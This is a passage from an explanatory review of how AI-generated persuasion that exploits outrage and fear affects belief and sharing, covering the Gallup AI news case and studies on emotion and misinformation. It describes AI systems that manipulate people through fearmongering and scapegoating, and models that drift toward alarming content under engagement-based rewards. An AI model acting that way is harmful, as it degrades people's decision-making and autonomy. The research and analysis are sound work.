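# Risks from AI persuasion that exploits outrage and fear

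## What does it mean for AI to exploit outrage and fear?

AI persuasion means using artificial intelligence systems to influence what people believe or do. These systems write articles and adverts, hold conversations, produce videos and pick the posts that appear in a social media feed. Some of what they produce works by making people angry or afraid. A person may direct a system to do this, as when a campaign orders a frightening advert. A system can also shift towards alarming material without anyone asking for it, because its developers reward it for holding attention.

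Moral outrage is anger, often mixed with disgust, at a perceived moral wrong. A fear appeal is a message that presents a threat to change what people think or do. Both are much older than AI, and neither is bad in itself. A campaign against drink-driving, for example, may well use both.

### An old robbery in Gallup

On 18 July 2026 an AI news outlet, Prism McKinley County, ran a story about the robbery and beating of two women at a Walmart in Gallup, New Mexico. The robbery had happened on 3 March 2020, a date the article gave further down. *As Gallup officials respond to recent flooding* (Lohmann, 2026) reported that the story drew about 250 shares and dozens of comments on Facebook, where the outlet had about 7,400 followers. Most of the comments complained about security at the store, one of the main places in town to buy groceries. Days later, while the streets were flooded, Prism ran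 a story about a woman who had drowned in a flood the year before. A city official said residents thought she had died in the current flood. The police responded with a post telling people to rely on verified sources.

Other towns have had similar trouble. The Star's *US cops say ignore AI-generated story of shooting that never happened* (2023) reports that police in Bridgeton, New Jersey, said an AI-written article about a Christmas Day killing was false. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025) describes an app that sent false alerts about the shooting of a teenager in Columbia, Missouri. Stan's *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (2026) describes video channels that invent stories of economic collapse.

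When someone uses AI to produce a frightening story, it is an empirical question whether the story reaches people's feeds, whether they read it, whether they share it, and whether it finally affects what they buy or how they vote. Evidence that AI wrote the story therefore does not by itself show that AI frightened a town.

According to Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news*, Prism says that AI writes and publishes all its stories without human input, while its parent company says that people supervise the operation as a whole. Zachary Metzger, who directs a Northwestern University project on local news, told the outlet that AI models with little local reporting to draw on will end up reusing events from years ago. If Metzger is right, the robbery story could have appeared without anyone planning to scare shoppers, though another producer might have planned to.

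We can't tell from the 250 shares how many people saw the story, or whether Facebook's ranking favoured it because it was alarming. Some commenters seem to have thought the robbery was recent, but commenters are a small, self-selected group, and other readers may have scrolled down, found the date and moved on. People who shared the story didn't necessarily believe it either, since people share stories to warn a relative, to ask whether they are true, or to mock them. Neither Lohmann nor Straight Arrow News reports whether anyone bought their groceries elsewhere.

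The Gallup case provides evidence of attention and sharing, a little evidence of belief (that the robbery had just happened), and almost none of opinion (for example, that the town needs more police) or action. These outcomes need to be measured separately because an emotional message can raise one and lower another.

### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Most AI researchers use "persuasion" broadly, to mean any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Because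 the effect only has to be likely, an attempt counts as manipulation even if it doesn't affect the target. A single message often mixes the two, as when a fitness coach cites good medical evidence and also shames a client's body.

Manipulation can bypass a person's reasoning without their noticing, or it can stir up a strong feeling that they are aware of but that works against their judgement. Anger and fear mostly work in the second way, since an outraged reader knows that he is outraged. El-Sayed and colleagues list several tactics of this type. Fearmongering exaggerates or invents dangers, for instance by repeating a minor threat or treating an isolated incident as a trend. Scapegoating puts the whole blame for a bad outcome on one person or group. The Bridgeton article both invented a danger and exaggerated it, by making up a killing and placing it "Amid Rising Gun Violence in Small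 Towns" in the headline.

The same paper separates process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy, whatever happens afterwards. Outcome harm is the harm that results from the changed belief or behaviour. If a chatbot invents a fire next door to frighten someone into buying a smoke alarm, the process is harmful even though the outcome may be good. The outcome can also be harmful when the process is not, as when an AI system gives honest, well-supported advice about diet and the user goes on to develop an eating disorder.

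Process harm and outcome harm require different tests. Developers can look for process harm in a system's output before releasing the system. Outcome harm depends heavily on the user. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one person and injure another who is already underweight. Detecting outcome harm requires following people over time. A low rate of one harm is therefore weak evidence that the rate of the other is low.

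### When anger and fear are warranted

Few people would call a doctor manipulative for showing a smoker a picture of a diseased lung, or call someone manipulative for describing a massacre in order to prevent another. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a way to distinguish manipulation from other appeals to emotion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses it alongside rival accounts. On Noggle's account, to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it does not suit the situation. Making someone feel guilty about a serious wrong they are about to commit need not be manipulative, because guilt suits that situation.

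Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models contains a similar rule, which allows Claude to appeal to emotion only in ways that are "accurate and relevant". Together, the two sources suggest testing whether the danger or injustice is real and about as large as the message makes it seem, and whether it bears on what the message asks the person to believe or do. One way to apply the test is to ask whether the feeling would last if the reader knew everything the writer knew or could easily have checked. A smoker who learns more about lung cancer stays afraid, but a Gallup shopper's fear mostly fades on learning that the robbery took place in 2020. A true account of a burglary fails on relevance if the seller uses it to push an insurance policy that excludes burglary.

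The test doesn't clearly cover nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. These all seem manipulative but need not give anyone a false belief or a misplaced emotion, so some philosophers count pressure as a separate form of manipulation. Philosophers also disagree about whose standard decides whether an emotion is unwarranted. Some say manipulators must themselves regard it as unwarranted, while others say it only has to be unwarranted in fact. This matters a good deal for AI because perhaps nobody intended anything in the Gallup story, which makes it hard to call the story manipulative on the first view. On the second view, it can be manipulative whatever its origin.

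The hardest part of the test is judging whether anger or fear is proportionate. Two people can agree on every fact about a tax cut or a border policy and still disagree about how angry it should make them, because they hold different values. The test works well for threats that are invented, misdated or irrelevant, but it is much less useful when the facts are right and people disagree about how much they matter. A company or government that used it to police political anger would be taking sides.

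### Four things that studies call "emotion"

Research on emotion and misinformation looks more contradictory than it is, partly because "emotion" has meant four different things.

One kind of emotion is the mood a person is already in before seeing a message. In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked 409 people how strongly they felt each of 20 states, such as "scared" or "hostile". They asked this before showing any headlines, so the headlines did not cause the moods people reported.

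Another is the emotion that a message arouses. In *Emotions in misinformation studies*, Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024) had 422 people in Austria read 24 true and false news items about COVID-19, and asked after each item what they felt and what their first thought was. After false items, people often wrote words like "nonsense" and "fake". Many were angry because they had already recognized the story as false, but on a rating scale their anger looks the same as that of someone who believed it.

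Emotional language is wording that expresses emotion, whether or not it makes readers feel any. "The dam upstream has failed" contains no emotional language but would terrify anyone living below the dam, while a post full of capital letters may not move its readers at all. Earlier studies mostly compared emotional posts with unemotional ones that also made different claims. In *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of wording by writing an emotional and a plain version of each false claim, keeping the core claim the same. For one experiment, they chose five pairs in which the emotional version had made test readers feel significantly worse and five in which it had not, so that they could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the feeling.

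Finally, an experimenter can tell people to rely on their feelings. In the second part of their paper, Martel and colleagues did this in four experiments with 3,884 participants. Some participants read that emotion leads to good decisions and that they should use it to judge the headlines, while others read the same advice about reason. These instructions change how people judge, without necessarily making them angrier or more afraid.

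A writer, human or AI, directly controls the wording and the choice of claim. The writer of a single message usually can't influence the reader's mood beforehand, but has more influence in a feed, where anger from one post carries over to the next.

### Measuring belief

Credulity is readiness to believe claims, true or false. Truth discernment is belief in true claims minus belief in false ones. Suppose a reader sees ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes 7 of the true and 3 of the false. Her discernment is 7 − 3 = 4. After some treatment, she believes 8 of the true and 5 of the false. She now believes 13 headlines instead of 10, so she is more credulous, and her discernment has dropped to 3. A study that measured only her belief in true headlines would have recorded an improvement.

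Many studies use rating scales instead of counts, but the arithmetic is the same. Participants in the Austrian survey rated the accuracy of true items at 67 out of 100 on average and false items at 23, a gap of 44 points.

Phillips and colleagues point out that higher discernment is not always better in daily life, because most people see far more true news than false. Suppose the reader, who at first believed 7 in 10 true headlines and 3 in 10 false ones, becomes warier and now believes 6 in 10 true headlines and 1 in 10 false ones. Her discernment rises from 4 to 5, but in a feed with 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, she rejects 9 more true stories to avoid 2 more false ones.

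Experiments on persuasion usually measure opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is full agreement with a statement. If people who talked to a chatbot average 55 and a control group averages 50, the effect is 5 percentage points. Everyone could have moved by 5 points, or one person in ten by 50, so the result does not mean that 5% of people changed their minds. The choice of control group matters as much as the size of the effect. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments by Google DeepMind, compared talking to a model with reading one-sided information cards. It also measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy).

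### Language models and the ways they reach people

A large language model, or "model" for short, is an AI system that is trained on text and can write and converse. It first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, and picks up the style of a police notice as readily as that of an angry tabloid. Developers then shape how the model behaves through post-training, for instance by training it further on examples of good answers or by rewarding some outputs over others.

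Rewarding outputs by hand is slow, so developers often build a second model, called a reward model, to score possible outputs. They can have the first model write a dozen replies and send only the one with the highest score, or they can adjust the first model so that high-scoring replies become more common. The replies users see then depend on what the score estimates, which might be how helpful people would find a reply, how far it would shift their opinion, or how likely they would be to keep chatting.

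The output reaches people in three main forms. The first is a single message, such as an article, advert or video, which is fixed after release, so a reader who objects gets no answer. The second is a conversation, in which the model can respond to objections. El-Sayed and colleagues see new risks in conversations: the model can adjust its tactics to each reply, a long exchange can persuade someone in steps too small to notice, and humans review only a fraction of the chats.

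A ranked feed selects from what others have posted and need not write anything itself. In many cases it selects by predicting engagement, which means clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Angry and grateful replies both count as engagement. The Gallup story was a single message that travelled through a feed. A survey experiment that shows every participant the same article can test how the article affects readers, but it leaves out the system that decided who would read it.

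## Do anger and fear make people believe false claims?

The evidence that anger and fear make people believe false claims is mixed. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, lists emotion as a cause of belief in misinformation and mentions experiments in which induced emotional states were associated with more belief in false news. In other research, telling people to trust their feelings makes them slightly more likely to believe false headlines, but writing those headlines in emotional language makes people less likely to believe them. Anger at a false story is often a sign that the reader has recognized it as false. There is less evidence on fear, but it suggests slightly more strongly that fear makes people believe false claims.

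### What the theory predicts

Early research on mood and judgement mostly compared good moods with bad ones, and found that people in a bad mood expected worse things to happen. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner thought this grouped together emotions that work differently. Their appraisal-tendency theory says that emotions come with quick judgements, called appraisals, about matters such as who caused the situation, how certain it is what happened, and whether one can do anything about it. An angry person typically feels sure of what happened, blames someone else and feels able to act, while a frightened person feels unsure and has little sense of control. According to the theory, these appraisals outlast the event that triggered them and affect how people judge unrelated matters, so a man who is furious about a parking fine will for a while be surer of himself and quicker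 to blame somebody when he reads the news.

People who already feel certain have little reason to check what they are told. *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) reviews several experiments in which angry people thought less carefully. In one of them, angry people relied more on the superficial features of a message, and less on the quality of its arguments, than worried people did. In another, researchers made people angry or sad and then gave them arguments for a city tax. Angry people were more convinced by the argument that traffic would get worse without the tax, and sad people were more convinced by the argument that infants with special needs would suffer.

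The theory grew out of research on risk and blame, so its predictions about false news have to be inferred. Anger should make people judge claims quickly and confidently, using mental shortcuts. Whether they believe more false claims depends on the shortcut. Someone who assumes the worst of a group he dislikes will accept a false story about it, but someone who assumes the other side publishes rubbish will reject its stories, true or false. The theory therefore predicts that anger makes people more confident and more partisan, but more likely to believe false claims only in some cases.

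In *Emotions, Partisanship, and Misperceptions*, an experiment on political misinformation, Weeks found roughly that anger led people to judge uncorrected falsehoods along party lines, and that anxiety sometimes made their initial beliefs depend less on party and more on the information around them.

The theory supports opposite predictions about fear. A person who feels unsure should examine claims more carefully, which should make her less likely to believe weak ones. But in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner also found that frightened people made pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people's estimates were about as optimistic as happy people's. Someone who thinks bad events are likely has more reason to believe a report that one has happened. The theory doesn't establish whether this effect is stronger than that of the more careful examination.

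The theory has also had mixed replication results. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the 2001 experiments with 780 Americans. They found the predicted pattern for optimism about risk in general and for positive and ambiguous events, but not for negative events or for people's willingness to take risks. The failure to replicate for negative events matters here because frightening news is mostly about such events.

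### The mood a reader arrives in

In Martel and colleagues' mood survey, people who reported stronger feelings beforehand believed the false headlines more. In the researchers' model, people with the strongest negative feelings rated false headlines 1.45 points above the bottom of a four-point accuracy scale, compared with 0.50 points for those with the weakest. Ratings of true headlines hardly changed, so people with stronger feelings were worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

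Feeling "scared" and feeling "hostile" were equally strongly linked to belief in false headlines, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that fear and anger have opposite effects. Feeling "excited" and "inspired" had links of the same size. Careless participants who gave high ratings to everything could explain this pattern. Martel and colleagues reply that carelessness should also have linked feeling "attentive", "alert" or "interested" to worse discernment, but they found no such link.

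Lühring and colleagues tried to reproduce this result in Austria and mostly failed. Neither anger nor any other mood predicted worse discernment. People who had been feeling afraid gave false items slightly higher ratings, but the link wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The failure isn't decisive, because Lühring and colleagues asked about mood over the past few days, whereas Martel and colleagues asked about mood at that moment, and the Austrian participants were mostly well educated and left of centre. In two of their American experiments, Phillips and colleagues found that people in a more negative mood believed false claims more. Those experiments contained no true claims, so they can't show whether these people were worse at telling true from false or more inclined to believe any claim.

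All of this evidence is correlational. Testing whether anger causes errors requires making people angry, as Greenstein and Franklin (2020) did in *Anger Increases Susceptibility to Misinformation*. The 72 students in their analysis watched eight minutes of a film showing a couple on a date. Half of them then dealt with an experimenter who insulted and interrupted them, lost documents and gave them pointless work, while the other half had a polite experimenter.

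Next the students answered 40 questions about the film. Twenty of the questions contained a false detail, for example by asking what Julia said before Daniel kissed her goodnight. The students then spent another 12 minutes writing about a time they had been angry or, in the calm group, about a museum visit. Finally they took a surprise test on whether each of 80 details came from the film, the questions, both or neither.

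Angry students were more likely than calm students to misremember false details as part of the film. They were no worse at remembering the true details, so anger had not impaired their memory overall. They were also more confident in their answers. Higher confidence was associated with higher accuracy among calm students (a correlation of 0.47) but with lower accuracy among angry students (−0.46).

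Appraisal-tendency theory predicts the confidence result, but another of its predictions failed. If anger makes people rely on mental shortcuts, angry students should have been especially prone to accept details that fit the usual script of a date, like the goodnight kiss, but they weren't. The evidence for the main effect is also weak, because with 72 students, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time.

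This experiment put the false details in the background of questions about something else. The students had no reason to suspect them, and nobody asked the students whether a claim was true. The result therefore applies better to a false aside in an otherwise accurate article than to an outrageous headline.

The finding about anger may not extend to other unpleasant feelings. *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event* reports that people who were more distressed by a film showed a smaller misinformation effect, but had worse memory for details they had been correctly reminded of. Distress isn't anger, so the two findings can both be true.

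### Telling people to trust their feelings

Martel and colleagues' four experiments come closest to a causal test of whether emotion affects belief in news. Telling people to rely on emotion raised the average rating of false headlines from 1.20 to 1.32 points above the bottom of a six-point scale. The paper reports this as a "10% increase" in belief, but the increase is from a low baseline, and people in the emotion group still thought the false headlines were more likely false than true.

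Ratings of true headlines didn't change detectably. Discernment was lower in the emotion group than in the other two groups, but the overall test of whether the instructions affected discernment narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069).

People told to use reason did no better than people given no advice, which suggests that most people were already trying to reason about the headlines. Consistent with this, the group given no advice rated its use of reason at 3.90 on a five-point scale and its use of emotion at 2.50. That left much less room to increase people's use of reason than their use of emotion.

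There are two main reasons for caution. First, the fourth experiment found essentially no effect. It recruited 1,175 people through a company called Lucid, while the first three recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Lucid participants followed the instructions less often, which may explain the different result. Second, the instruction was blunt. People who have just read that "emotion leads to good decision-making" may guess what the researcher hopes to see and answer accordingly.

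Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that anger or fear makes people gullible. For many headlines, the feeling people relied on might have been a vague sense that the story sounded right.

### Feelings about the headline itself

In *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues showed 998 people 16 political headlines each, half of them false. For each headline, participants said whether it described a real event and chose from a row of cartoon faces to show how it made them feel. They reported some emotion for 69% of the headlines.

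People were much more likely to believe headlines that moved them. The odds that a participant would call a true headline accurate were about 3.3 times as high when she felt an emotion as when she felt nothing. For a false headline, they were about 4.2 times as high. Belief rose more for false headlines than for true ones, so people were worse at telling the two apart. The researchers point out that part of this difference may be an artefact, because most people already believed the true headlines and those ratings had less room to rise.

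Belief probably causes a lot of the emotion reflected in these figures. A report that the government has cancelled an election will alarm a reader who thinks it might be true, but not one who has already dismissed it. The study can't separate this effect from any effect of emotion on belief.

Anger was the exception, because people were better at telling true from false when they felt angry at a headline that went against their politics. This doesn't fit well with the idea that anger makes people careless. A possible explanation comes from the Austrian survey, in which many people were angry because they had spotted a falsehood. Lühring and colleagues found that 3.7% of the words in people's first thoughts about false items expressed anger, compared with 1.1% for true items. The people who were best and worst at recognizing false items were angrier about them than those in the middle.

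In the same survey, participants who agreed with more myths about COVID-19 reacted more angrily to true news. If people mostly get angry when a story contradicts what they already believe, anger will accompany good discernment among well-informed people and poor discernment among misinformed ones. This may be why results differ between countries. Bago and colleagues cite research on COVID-19 in South Korea in which angrier people were worse at telling true from false.

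Asking people about their feelings has weaknesses, so some researchers have tried to avoid it. PsyPost's *Negative emotions are linked to higher trust in political statements* describes a study that recorded participants' sweat and heart rate as they read, and used software to estimate emotions from their faces. Negative emotions were associated with more trust in the statements, although participants could still tell true statements from false ones on average. This doesn't fit well with the idea that anger is a sign of disbelief. However, the software may misclassify a frown of concentration as anger, so the result calls for caution.

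If feelings about a headline make it harder to judge whether it is true, reducing them should help. Bago and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In the first, with 1,007 people, some participants tried to think about the headlines in a detached way, while others tried to hide any feelings so well that an onlooker would not notice them. Hiding feelings seemed to help people tell true headlines from false ones, but the researchers only made that comparison after looking at a graph of the results. They then ran it again twice, with about 3,000 people each time. In the second repeat, they used newer headlines and put the instruction above every one. They found no benefit in either repeat.

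This is good evidence that telling people to keep a straight face won't protect them from false news. It is weaker evidence that emotion is harmless, because the researchers didn't check whether the instruction reduced what people felt, and people can hide an emotion while still feeling it.

### Emotional wording lowers belief

Unlike the researchers above, Phillips and colleagues varied the wording of each claim but kept its core the same. They expected emotional claims to resist fact-checks, but found that people believed those claims less in the first place.

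In two experiments, emotional wording made people believe false claims less when no fact-check was attached. On a five-point scale, it lowered belief by 0.33 points in the first experiment, where 1,005 people each rated three claims, and by 0.36 points in the second, where 1,002 people each rated four. Fact-checks reduced belief less for the emotional versions, mainly because people already believed those versions less.

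The third experiment was a reanalysis of 509 people's answers to 32 headlines, half of them true. Emotional wording lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points on a six-point scale and in true ones by 0.14, so the gap in belief between true and false headlines widened from 1.79 points to 2.00.

As with the wary reader in the earlier example, the wider gap came with a loss of belief in true headlines. In a feed with more than 2.5 true headlines for every false one, emotional wording would, in total, reduce belief in true claims more than in false ones. Most people's feeds are probably well past that ratio. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of many studies of news judgements, finds that people already tend to be too sceptical of true news, so they may have little trust to lose.

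The most likely explanation is that readers treat emotional wording as a sign of an unreliable source. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a review of psychological factors, cites supporting evidence from a study by Deng and Chau, in which readers of online news became sceptical of articles containing angry expressions. The review sensibly concludes that expressing anger in an article is different from arousing it in readers.

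**Variation between claims.** Across the 45 claims in the three experiments, emotional wording lowered belief by 0.22 points on average, but the true effects varied from claim to claim with a standard deviation of about 0.27. If these effects follow a bell curve, emotional wording would raise belief for roughly one claim in five. Phillips and colleagues had too few claims to work out which ones, but suggest that the topic or the presence of blame might matter. This gap matters for deliberate manipulation because a propagandist can test many versions and keep the ones that raise belief, even if emotional wording lowers it on average.

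Only half of the ten pairs in the second experiment differed clearly in the feelings they aroused, and the paper gives contradictory results for those pairs. According to the results section, belief dropped about two-thirds less for them than for the other pairs. According to the discussion, they were, if anything, associated with more scepticism. The reported statistics support the results section, so the sentence in the discussion is probably a mistake.

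If the results section is right, emotional wording itself made readers less likely to believe a claim, and any feelings it aroused partly offset that effect. Text written in an outraged style that leaves readers unmoved would then be the least believable. However, the comparison rests on ten pairs about different topics, so something other than feeling could explain the result.

Phillips and colleagues then looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, in the Community Notes programme on the social media platform X. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. The researchers used software to score the emotional language in 58,358 notes. As the share of negative language rose from about 7% to 60%, the predicted chance that a rater would call the note helpful fell from 63% to 49%. Positive language was also associated with lower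 ratings, but the drop was smaller.

A helpfulness rating is a rough measure of belief, and people who write angry notes may also write worse ones. Emotional language went with worse ratings for notes, but with more engagement for the posts that the notes were correcting. Posts with a great deal of negative language got about 15% more likes and 34% more reposts than posts with very little, after adjusting for factors such as the poster's follower count. These results don't conflict, since people can share posts they don't believe.

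This difference is also the main reason not to be too reassured by the experiments. Participants were asked to judge accuracy, and they answered straight after reading. Someone scrolling through a feed may never consider whether a post is true. She may also remember an emotional claim longer than a plain one, and forget that she doubted it. The experiments tested only text, so we can't infer from them how people would respond to a video of a weeping witness. They also grouped anger, sadness and worry together as "negative" emotion. Phillips and colleagues note that the direct effect of moral outrage on persuasion had not been tested.

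### How the findings fit together

Studies of whether emotion makes people credulous changed or measured different things, so their results seem to conflict. A reader's mood is not reliably linked to belief in false news. The link appeared in American samples but mostly vanished in an Austrian one. Relying on feelings slightly increases belief in false news. The feelings a headline arouses are correlated with belief in general, but believing the headline probably causes a good part of the feeling, and anger often accompanies disbelief. Emotional wording usually lowers belief.

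Real messages combine these effects, which can cancel out. Suppose a post in capital letters claims that the council is hiding a poisoned water supply. The capitals make the post look unreliable, which lowers belief in the claim. A reader who already distrusts the council gets angry and finds that the claim fits her views, which makes her more likely to believe it. A reader who trusts the council also gets angry, but at the person who posted it. An experiment that averaged across both kinds of reader might find that anger had no effect.

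The findings also suggest that a frightening false claim is most credible when it is worded calmly. The plain warning about the failed dam, if it were false, would be an example. None of these experiments tests that case directly. A direct test would have to vary how threatening a claim is while keeping it equally plausible, which is difficult because extreme threats are usually less plausible.

### Fear on its own

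Much less of this research is about fear than about anger, and the evidence on fear is mainly correlational. The clearest result, from Austria, is that the more anxious a false item made people, the more accurate they thought it was. There was no sign of a group like the one found for anger, who reacted strongly because they had spotted the falsehood. This makes sense, since people can be furious at a story they know is false but are rarely frightened by one. It also makes the result weak evidence that anxiety causes belief. A reader who believes that a vaccine is dangerous will be anxious when she reads about it, whether or not anxiety helped cause that belief.

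Other studies suggest a smaller role for fear. Bago and colleagues found that people who felt fear at a headline were slightly worse at telling true from false, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. *Fuel for Fake News* (Chen, 2025), a dissertation that compared anger, fear and joy in 600 American adults, found that fear made people less willing to share political information they had judged true. So even if fear does increase belief in a claim, it may slow the claim's spread. Anger made people with strong partisan hostility more confident and more willing to share, but it had the opposite effect on people with little such hostility.

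Weeks found that anxious people depend more on the information around them, which may explain how fear can make people both vigilant and credulous. Fear may lead people to look for information without making them good at judging it. If so, its effect depends on what they find. During the flooding in Gallup, a worried resident who looked for news and found a police bulletin would have been better informed. If he had first found the story about the previous year's drowning, he could have come to believe that someone had just died.

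## Do anger and fear make people share more, and do feeds reward it?

Anger makes people somewhat more willing to share news, whether true or false. Anxious people also say they would share more, though it is less clear that they do. The ranking algorithm of Twitter, now called X, has shown users angrier posts than they would have seen in a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. Most of this evidence concerns sharing or stated willingness to share, not belief.

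### A million links

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues analysed 1,063,298 links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets, and ran two experiments with 1,475 people. In the Facebook and Twitter data, they counted links to websites that professionals rated low-quality as misinformation and links to high-quality sites as trustworthy, without checking each article. This made it possible to study a million links, but it meant that true articles on low-quality sites counted as misinformation.

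The researchers measured outrage on Facebook by counting Anger Reactions, the angry faces users can click under a post. On Twitter, they used software to detect expressions of moral outrage in the replies. The Twitter method measures outrage more directly, since a person can click an angry face out of mere annoyance.

There were four pairs of studies, each with one on Facebook (a) and one on Twitter (b). Study 1 used articles posted in 2017 by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to stir up discord in American politics. Study 2 used links from 2020 and 2021 to websites that the agency had drawn on. The agency presumably meant to provoke people with both good and bad sources, which makes it harder for Studies 1 and 2 to show that misinformation provokes more. Study 3 compared good and bad links posted by the same users, so differences in audience are less likely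 to explain its results. Study 4 replaced the two categories with a continuous scale of source quality.

| Study | Links or tweets | Extra outrage at misinformation | Outrage and shares, trustworthy | Outrage and shares, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a Facebook | 9,026 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 2a Facebook | 192,108 | 2.33 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 3a Facebook | 211,535 | 1.23 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 4a Facebook | 650,629 | 1.97 | – | – |
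| 1b Twitter | 3,329 | 2.66 | 2.42 | 3.31 |
| 2b Twitter | 10,550 | 1.87 | 5.39 | 9.05 |
| 3b Twitter | 16,617 | 1.57 | 10.15 | 6.89 |
| 4b Twitter | 14,033 | 1.35 | – | – |

The Facebook and Twitter figures can't be compared with each other because the Facebook figures are regression coefficients, where 0 means no relationship, and the Twitter figures are odds ratios, where 1 means no relationship.

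Misinformation drew more outrage than trustworthy news in all eight studies. In all six studies that examined the link between outrage and sharing, posts that drew more outrage were also shared more, whether or not the source was trustworthy. On Facebook, this link was stronger for misinformation. On Twitter, it was stronger for misinformation in two studies and weaker in the third. So outrage seems to increase sharing of trustworthy news nearly as much as sharing of misinformation, and misinformation seems to benefit mainly because it provokes more outrage.

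These findings don't show that outrage causes sharing, because a widely seen post will collect more angry reactions and more shares even if neither leads to the other. The Facebook result held when McLoughlin and colleagues adjusted for audience size. Widely seen tweets also get more replies, which give outrage more chances to appear, so some of the very large Twitter ratios may partly reflect reach.

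In one experiment, 730 Americans read 20 headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false. Half the headlines had provoked outrage in a pilot test and half had not. People were more willing to share the outrageous ones (a coefficient of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.40), and the increase was about the same for true and false headlines. Overall, they were about as willing to share false headlines as true ones. The outrageous headlines may also have been more surprising or about more important subjects, so outrage may not explain the whole increase.

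The other experiment asked 745 people to rate the headlines' accuracy. Outrage had no detectable effect on how well people told true headlines from false ones, but the estimate was imprecise. The confidence interval ran from −0.38 to 0.68, while the difference between ratings of true and false headlines was only 0.65, so a large effect in either direction is hard to rule out.

### Sharing without reading

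In Facebook's data, links with more Anger Reactions were also shared more often by people who hadn't opened them. The coefficients were slightly larger for misinformation (0.63, 0.33 and 0.31 in the three studies) than for trustworthy sources (0.50, 0.31 and 0.30). McLoughlin and colleagues take these unread shares as a sign that outrage strengthens motives for sharing that have nothing to do with accuracy, such as showing loyalty to a political group or taking a moral stand. If they are right, reminding people to think about accuracy may have little effect.

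I would put less weight on this result than on the others.

Links with more reactions of any other kind, including happy and sad ones, also had more unread shares, so the pattern isn't limited to anger. The analysis also counted unread shares, not the proportion of shares that were unread. When more people share a link, the number who share it without reading it usually rises too, even if nobody has become more careless.

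### What the anger is about

Lühring and colleagues found in Austria that well-informed readers often get angry at a false story because they have recognized it as false. A count of Anger Reactions doesn't separate this anger from anger at the events in the story. Outraged replies on Twitter are similarly ambiguous, because many may be attacks on the person who posted the link.

This matters less for reach than for belief. A user who reposts a false story to denounce it still shows it to her followers, and McLoughlin and colleagues point out that an algorithm may promote an article because of outrage that users meant as criticism. They also suggest, but did not test, that outrage gives people an excuse, because someone caught sharing a false story can say that it would have been outrageous if true.

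*The temporal nature of emotions and misinformation*, a conference presentation, covers about 138 million tweets by roughly 29,000 Austrian users between 2019 and 2023. Only 14% of the users ever shared a link to an untrustworthy news site. Users who generally expressed more anger, or whose anger fluctuated more, were more likely to share such links, but the emotion a user expressed at a particular moment didn't predict whether they would share one. This suggests that a good part of the correlation between anger and misinformation comes from differences between users. It doesn't rule out an effect of momentary anger, because the software could only detect anger that people expressed in their tweets, and an angry person can share a link without writing anything.

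### Anger, disgust and haste

The anger and disgust in moral outrage might affect sharing differently. *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments in China in which Jiang, Yu, Guo and Peng tried to separate their effects.

In the first, 223 people read 24 false headlines about acts ranging from harmless to seriously wrong. Each headline had a label rating its source's credibility from 0% to 100%. People were more willing to share headlines from credible sources and headlines about serious wrongs. They paid less attention to the credibility label when the researchers asked them to rate either the accuracy of the news or the morality of the events before deciding whether to share.

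The second experiment, with 116 students, compared anger with disgust. Before deciding whether to share each of 18 false headlines, some students rated how angry they felt, some rated how disgusted they felt, and others did a neutral task. The anger group was more willing than the others to share headlines from low-credibility sources. Rating disgust made no difference compared with the neutral task. This fits the common view that anger moves people to confront someone while disgust moves them to keep away. However, asking people how angry they are is a mild way to change their emotions, and may mostly have drawn their attention to anger they already felt.

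In the third experiment, which used a stronger method, 63 students wrote about a memory that made them intensely angry, then decided whether to share 36 true and false headlines. Anger made them decide faster and on less evidence, but it did not change their ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

The researchers analysed the choices and how long they took using the drift-diffusion model, which explains how people could keep this ability and still make worse decisions. The model treats a decision between two options as a running tally of evidence that starts at zero. The tally moves towards the correct option at an average rate *v*, called the drift, while random noise of size *s* pushes it back and forth. The person decides when the tally reaches +*a*, the threshold for the correct option, or −*a*, the threshold for the wrong one. A cautious person has a high threshold and waits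 for more evidence.

The chance of a correct choice is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²)).

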